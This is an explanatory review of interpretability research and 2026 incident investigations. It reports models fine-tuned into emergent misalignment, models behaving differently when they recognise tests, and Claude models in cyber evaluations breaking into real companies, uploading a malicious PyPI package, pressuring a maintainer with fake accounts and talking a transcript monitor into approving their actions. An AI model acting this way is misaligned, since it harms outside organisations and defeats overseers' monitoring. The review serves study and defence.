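### Steering during training

If a dataset is likely to instil an unwanted trait, a developer can remove the worst examples or use preventative steering, which means adding that trait's persona vector during fine-tuning. Suppose the training replies have a sycophancy level of 10 and the model starts at 2. Without steering, training has to change the parameters enough to raise the level by 8. If steering raises it by 6, the parameter changes need to add only 2, so the model is at 4 when the developer switches the steering off after training. These numbers are invented, and the effects in a real network do not add up so neatly.

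*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested preventative steering on three open models, using the original method to extract the vectors. Steering limited the shift in traits but did not prevent it. Without steering, models fine-tuned on data that showed a trait scored between 89% and 100% for that trait. With the strongest steering, sycophancy reached only 28% in Llama-3.1-8B, but 60% and 76% in two Qwen models. Hallucination stayed between 70% and 95%.

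Earlier work had recommended preventative steering because it preserves a model's MMLU scores. Tang and colleagues confirmed that these scores hardly moved, but found that steering changed how often the models answered harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-14B, steering with the hallucination vector cut the success rate of attacks on one benchmark from 91% to 6%, a far larger change than the one in hallucination. Much of this drop may have come from restoring refusals that training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened. Steering the same model with the sycophancy vector left the attack success rate unchanged but raised compliance with unsafe prompts on another benchmark from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

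Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors from the original models during text generation. Trait scores fell below 6% and the text mostly stayed coherent, but coherence dropped to 40% in Llama at the strongest hallucination setting. This doesn't show that subtraction works better than preventative steering, because the original models had never been trained on the bad data.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

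Training on narrow bad data can also change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of the data. Betley and others found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on code with deliberate security flaws, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it with bad advice on other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). For example, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

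To find out what fine-tuning had changed, researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared each feature's average activation before and after. They steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features that had increased most and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving the text mostly coherent. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models reduced the misalignment.

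The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Several other features respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. The researchers suggest that the model learned these characters from its original training text. Playing such a character makes bad advice more likely, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the character, and the model also takes on the rest of the character's behaviour. No single feature explains everything. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while the satire feature did increase factual errors.

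In the main comparison, the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. The feature was already much more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

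The signal at 5% correctly indicated bad data, but a developer who wants to predict misbehaviour might count it as a false alarm, because no one had shown that this model would misbehave. The researchers had also found the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned. When they ranked features using only the training data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features were still in the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise that these were the ones that mattered. They describe their case as a relatively easy audit, with a known behaviour and brief fine-tuning.

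Reversing the effect took very little training. After 35 steps, each with four examples of secure code, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced the figure to 0.5%, although that model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to normal after 180 steps. A developer could have tried this ordinary fine-tuning without knowing about any feature. The autoencoder helped explain the misalignment and might also help detect it.

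Results from 2026 mostly support the explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned ones almost back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant directions before creating any misaligned model and compared them with random ones. This answers the objection that the features merely describe a change after it has happened.

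A rival account is that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes to test between the two accounts by repeating the harmful training while forcing the model to preserve its answers in each persona, then checking whether its default character still turns harmful.

The outcome also depends on the model's state when the bad training begins. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to different checkpoints of a model and found that some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. The training data were identical, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the data alone. A method that examines the model might predict it, but a forecast tested on one checkpoint may fail on the next.

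### Detecting harmful requests

Sparse autoencoders did no better than strong baselines at detection. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on using them to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They had expected a classifier based on a few readable features to carry over to new kinds of prompt better than an ordinary linear probe, which can pick up many accidental patterns in its training data.

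The test set contained jailbreaks absent from the training data and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question. The linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on this set. Single features did much worse. Classifiers that combined about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but less accurate on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

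Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's reconstruction lost information, and a small reconstruction error can matter most on unfamiliar inputs. When a linear probe read the reconstruction instead of the original activation, its AUROC fell by only about 0.001 on the training data, but by 0.04 to 0.05 on the new prompts.

The probe worked here, unlike the one in the test on prices described earlier, which lost most of its usefulness when the currency changed. Smith and colleagues had deliberately varied their training data and used the autoencoder to help clean it. One of the best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, which separated the two sets because only the harmless one contained questions. A probe trained on the uncleaned data would presumably have learned this shortcut, so the comparison somewhat understates the autoencoder's contribution.

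*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison over many datasets. Autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of other methods did not consistently improve on those methods alone. Simple methods could also find accidental patterns and poor-quality data, which had seemed to be a strength of autoencoders. The DeepMind team gave autoencoder research a lower priority, though they still expected it to help with exploring unexplained behaviour, where nobody has labels to train a probe.

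*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested linear probes and autoencoders on combinations of features that were missing from the training data, and both failed. With superposition, a concept can look linear on the combinations a probe has seen but not on others. Good results on new jailbreaks therefore don't guarantee good results on prompts that mix familiar elements in an unfamiliar way.

### What successful steering proves

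Jørgensen and Hansen argue that if steering with a feature produces the concept in its label, the label must be right. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this kind of evidence cannot settle what a direction represents. For small changes, adding v changes the output by roughly Jv, where J is the table of rates of change from the chosen layer to the output. If n is any direction to which the output does not respond, then Jn = 0 and

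J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

Steering with v + n therefore has the same effect as steering with v. For example, if an activation has three numbers and the output depends only on the first, the vectors (2, 0, 0) and (2, 5, −3) steer equally well, although their cosine similarity is only about 0.32. The paper found such equivalent directions for different models, traits and ways of extracting the vector.

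Successful steering shows that v has some component that affects the behaviour. It doesn't show that the whole of v represents the trait, or that the model uses this direction when nobody is steering it. Jørgensen and Hansen's evidence is better than steering alone, because they named each feature from the texts that activate it and then found that steering with it produced text on the same subject. The two tests still largely agreed when they chose the features without using effects on the output.

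A vector may also affect several concepts at once. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows that a learned direction can be a mixture such as v = 0.8a + 0.6b, where a and b are separate concepts. If a is hallucination and b is refusal, a test that scores only hallucination will miss v's effect on refusal. Tang and colleagues found the effect on refusals only because they also measured refusals.

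Failed steering is also hard to interpret. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes layers where a concept was present in the activations but adding its direction had no effect, because the direction did not yet line up with the model's output. The same method worked in later layers. A researcher who had tried only the earlier layers might have concluded that the model did not represent the concept.

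## Use on models before and after release

A laboratory examining its own model before release has no list of planted behaviours to check its findings against. It uses internal evidence mainly for questions that the model's outputs cannot settle, such as whether the model has recognised a test without saying so. This evidence usually supplements other evidence. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic gives several reasons to think that a model could not have undermined the company's assessment of its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). These include "exploratory" interpretability investigations, experiments with planted behaviours, tests of the model's ability to sabotage work, and checks on whether its written reasoning is faithful.

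### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at recognising tests, so researchers found it hard to tell whether it was aligned or was behaving well because it guessed it was being watched. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, seems to recognise tests even more often than Claude Opus 4.6.

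Researchers can use steering to check whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. They subtract from its activations a direction that separates obvious tests from realistic conversations, and see whether its behaviour changes. Unlike counting how often the model writes that it is being tested, this can also cover cases where it recognises a test and writes nothing. It also avoids putting the idea into the prompt, as asking the model would. When Anthropic suppressed representations of this kind in Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

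We would expect this result if recognising the tests had been suppressing the misbehaviour, but it could have other causes. Strong steering can damage a model, so researchers also need to subtract random directions of the same length and check that these have less effect. The direction may also represent something broader than tests. Contrived scenarios often look suspicious as well as artificial, and a model that has become less sensitive to suspicious details may be easier to lead into doing harm, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The steered model's rate of misbehaviour also isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary use, because users talk to the model without steering.

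### Mythos 5 on the real internet

A model can also behave worse when it treats its situation as artificial. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a secret. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

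In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

At first Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet around it was a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic withdrew this interpretation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote. Anthropic now wanted to know whether Mythos 5 really believed the internet was a simulation, whether it had adopted that belief because doing so let it continue, and whether knowing the internet was real would have stopped it.

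The investigators got most of their answers from text alone. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original transcript, the model had clearly said that the system was real only three times, or for about 1% of its actions.

The investigators also edited the transcript at chosen points and let the model continue from there. When they added evidence that the system was real just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, the share of continuations that mentioned that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Adding a line that said outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original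 route, although in 22% of those continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

When the investigators reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns had followed. How recently it had been reminded was a better predictor of whether it would stop than what it wrote about simulations.

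### What the activations added

Anthropic used two tools to look for uncertainty that Mythos 5 represented internally but did not express in its output. Natural-language autoencoders turn activations into text. The template lens, or T-lens, is a newer tool that measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a large collection of text. If an activation resembles the average for "perhaps", the model may be representing uncertainty even though it writes something else.

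Anthropic also applied the autoencoders to answers the models gave when investigators interrupted a transcript with a question. It looked for signs of rationalisation, such as an explanation describing the model as building a justification for continuing. It counted a signal only if it appeared in at least three of five explanations of the same answer. The table includes an unnamed research model responsible for another of the incidents.

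| What the tool indicated | How often | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated (T-lens) | 11.6% of tokens | 8.2% in matched text |
| "This is real", where Mythos 5 called it simulated (NLA) | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None reported |
| Rationalisation in Mythos 5's answers (NLA) | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None reported |
| Rationalisation in the research model's answers (NLA) | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable signal where it chose to stop |

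In one example from the second row, Mythos 5 wrote that it had reached a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, but the explanation described a real one. Anthropic concluded that the results "weakly" suggested that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state, but were inconclusive on their own.

This caution is justified because an autoencoder's verbaliser is itself a copy of the model under study. Separate copies of Mythos 5 identified most of the evidence as real when given it without the rest of the transcript. If the activation carries details of a genuine payment page, the verbaliser could infer from them that the page is real and report this as Mythos 5's conclusion, even if Mythos 5 had not reached it.

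Anthropic points out that the rationalisation signals also have an innocent explanation. In these answers the model argues that its surroundings are simulated, and it would probably continue the task afterwards, so "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text.

The comparison for the research model does not rule out the innocent explanation. The model was asked what it would do if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it indicated that it would not proceed, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. If the comparison group was the remaining 15 answers, a signal that appears in 5% of cases would be absent from all of them about half the time by chance (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46). The innocent explanation also predicts that the signal would be absent, because an answer in which the model stops contains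 no argument for continuing.

The tools' vocabulary adds to the difficulty. One explanation described the model as continuing its attack "with a clean conscience". Anthropic's verbalisers are first trained on another model's accounts of what a language model must be "thinking", so they may use the language of motives whether or not it fits. In *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions*, Woodward and Rogoyski similarly argue that Anthropic's own terms "motivated reasoning" and "willing" imply intent and may mislead or alarm readers.

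### Motives that text could test

The third incident was easier to explain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as the fictional target of its exercise. When investigators interrupted it with questions, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission to access the system.

If this account of the model's motive was right, its behaviour should change with evidence about whether it had permission, but not with evidence about whether the site was real. Making and testing this prediction did not require reading the model's activations. In the unedited transcript, the model accessed the real site in about 69% of continuations. Adding a registration record that showed an established business left the rate at 67%. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced it to 23%, most of which was only reading, and a more forceful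 note in the user's turn reduced it to zero.

The research model's case was partly similar. The model looked for its target after the machine shut down, decided that it was inside a replica of the internet, and broke into an outside system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When investigators replayed that moment, the model backed away within ten turns in only 5.5% of continuations. It always backed away when they started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never did when they started it with a statement that everything was simulated.

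That experiment shows that the stated belief affects what the model does. It can't show whether an unstated belief was already affecting the model, because writing the belief into the reasoning states it. A tool that examines the model's internals could help answer that question.

### Readings that nobody can mark

After a real incident, unlike in an auditing game, nobody knows the true answer. Suppose that on a share π of its actions, Mythos 5 represented the internet as real while writing that it was simulated. If the autoencoder detects this with probability d and gives a false alarm with probability f, the share of actions with a signal is

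o = πd + (1 − π)f

and therefore

π = (o − f) / (d − f)

Anthropic measured o at about 19%. If d is 50% and the false-alarm rate f is 2%, the model represented the internet as real on about 35% of these actions. That figure falls to about 22% if f is 10%, and to zero if f is 19%. Running the autoencoder on transcripts from a network that really was simulated would give some idea of f, although the model could have unstated doubts there too.

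When the right answer isn't known, researchers can check a reading by seeing whether different methods agree or by intervening. Anthropic treats agreement between the T-lens and the autoencoder as meaningful evidence that a concept was present in the activations. But both tools read the same activations, so their agreement can't show that the model used the concept. The model's answers to follow-up questions are a more independent source, and they also suggested that its stated confidence was unreliable. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the investigators described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. However, these answers changed with the wording of the question, so they are an unreliable standard for judging other evidence.

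The September assessment describes many edits to transcripts but none to activations. A direct test would suppress the model's representation of the internet as real and see whether its actions changed. Its actions might well stay the same, because the added evidence made Mythos 5 much more likely to write that the target could be real but did not significantly change how often it acted outside the exercise. In that case, detecting an unstated doubt would help in judging the model's honesty but would be of little use for predicting its actions.

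Anthropic says that in practice it trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is surprising, since Anthropic began the investigation by withdrawing a claim based on written reasoning. But it shows that the company is far from trusting a reading of the model's internals over the transcript when the two conflict. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and the assessment leaves open whether Mythos 5's stated belief was genuine.

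### A second investigation from outside

A separate incident shows that investigators can learn a lot without examining a model's activations. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI had deliberately given the models it tested internet access. Across 122 runs with several models, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

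Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the question in simulated copies of the original test. They gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked it about the consequences. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Editing the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not lower the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

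The model often gave bad reasons for concluding that its target was simulated, but never for concluding that the target was real. Honest confusion should produce some errors of both kinds, so this pattern is good evidence of bias. The evidence comes entirely from what the model wrote and did.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer who follows this advice can decide that a model is unsafe to use without first establishing what the model believed.

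Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began its attack on the project in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they had recognised the evaluation. The reason matters for predicting how later models will behave.

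An obvious way to investigate would be to suppress the newer models' recognition of tests, as Anthropic had done with Sonnet 4.5, but the result is hard to predict. In Anthropic's simulated version of the earlier incidents, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. If that statement reflects what drives them, suppressing the recognition should make them behave better. Because the outcome could go either way, the two sides would learn more from this experiment than from another description of what the models seem to think.

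### Anthropic and Google DeepMind change priorities

Cases like these influenced Anthropic's plans. Jack Lindsey explained the new priorities of its interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). The team's main long-term aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now focuses on monitoring misalignment that models do not put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise. Lindsey wants work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

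One of his main reasons is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The other is the growing number of incidents to investigate, in which people often dispute what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

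The PyPI incident shows why monitors that rely on written reasoning can fail. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the talk of simulation led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When the investigators removed the reasoning and showed it only the actions, it flagged about 50%. This simple fix doesn't require activations, so a monitor that reads them would have to outperform it to be worth running.

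The remedy would not have worked in every case. In the research model's case, the same monitor detected the harm only because the model had described it. If a model behaved the same way but wrote nothing, a tool that detected unstated recognition of harm would be useful. But nobody has shown that current tools can do this reliably, and there is reason for doubt because three of them failed to improve predictions of ordinary behaviour.

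Simpler internal monitors are already in use. OpenAI uses activation probes as a first filter in its monitoring. Anthropic scored the three transcripts with the probes in its cybersecurity classifiers. The probes flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, enough to end the session many times over. However, many of the flagged turns came before the models had reached the internet, when they were attacking practice systems as instructed. The probes detected hacking, but the dispute was about whether the model knew that it was attacking someone it shouldn't.

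The compute needed to read activations also limits where a laboratory can use the more elaborate tools. After discovering a fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. A natural-language autoencoder uses about 500 tokens per explanation, so describing a single activation from each of those 9.2 million transcripts would take about 4.6 billion tokens. For now, it is better suited to examining transcripts that a method requiring less compute has already found.

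Finding root causes may be the harder of Lindsey's two aims. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Its best clue came from resuming training from a partly trained version of the model, with more tasks designed to teach limits, including impossible ones that rewarded the model for giving up. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic chose to use. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left such tasks out. To improve on retraining, an internal method would have to identify the problem before the training run or point to a cause that nobody had thought of testing.

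Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Smith and six colleagues described how they moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They try to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, choose those where their skills give them an advantage, and measure progress by experiment. The team had already given sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

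Many researchers were disappointed with the older tools. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes researchers giving up hope that one technique would explain everything. Anthropic made its announcement weeks before 2027, the year by which Amodei had hoped interpretability could reliably detect most model problems.

### The case for full understanding

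The difficulty of checking internal readings is a good reason not to give up the older aim. If researchers knew how Mythos 5 chose its next action, they could see whether its representation of the internet as real affected the choice, and they could check the autoencoder's explanations against what they knew. Without that knowledge, they have to test a monitor on planted behaviours, which may differ from the misalignment it is supposed to detect, or on real incidents where nobody knows the right answer.

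Choosing methods by their results on current problems favours problems that researchers can already measure. Researchers get no feedback on a mechanism that stays off in every available test. Trying to account for every part of a network at least gives them a reason to ask what an unexplained part does. If a complete account takes ten years, teams that require results within 18 months are unlikely to produce one.

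Developers are releasing models now, so a laboratory that has to explain an attack on a real company can't wait for a complete theory. Work on real incidents may also reveal tool weaknesses that controlled experiments miss. Neither laboratory has to give up basic research, although a team that investigates incidents has less time for it.

The strength of the case depends partly on whether full understanding is possible. If Cammarata is right that most neurons already have one main function, the older aim would look much more realistic. Zvi's *I Can See Everything* collects reactions to the claim. Dean Ball of OpenAI suggested that it might be one of the most important days in the history of deep learning, while several interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were much less impressed. Zvi considers it an important finding about how language models form, but not a sign that interpretability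 will soon be solved.

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in this work.
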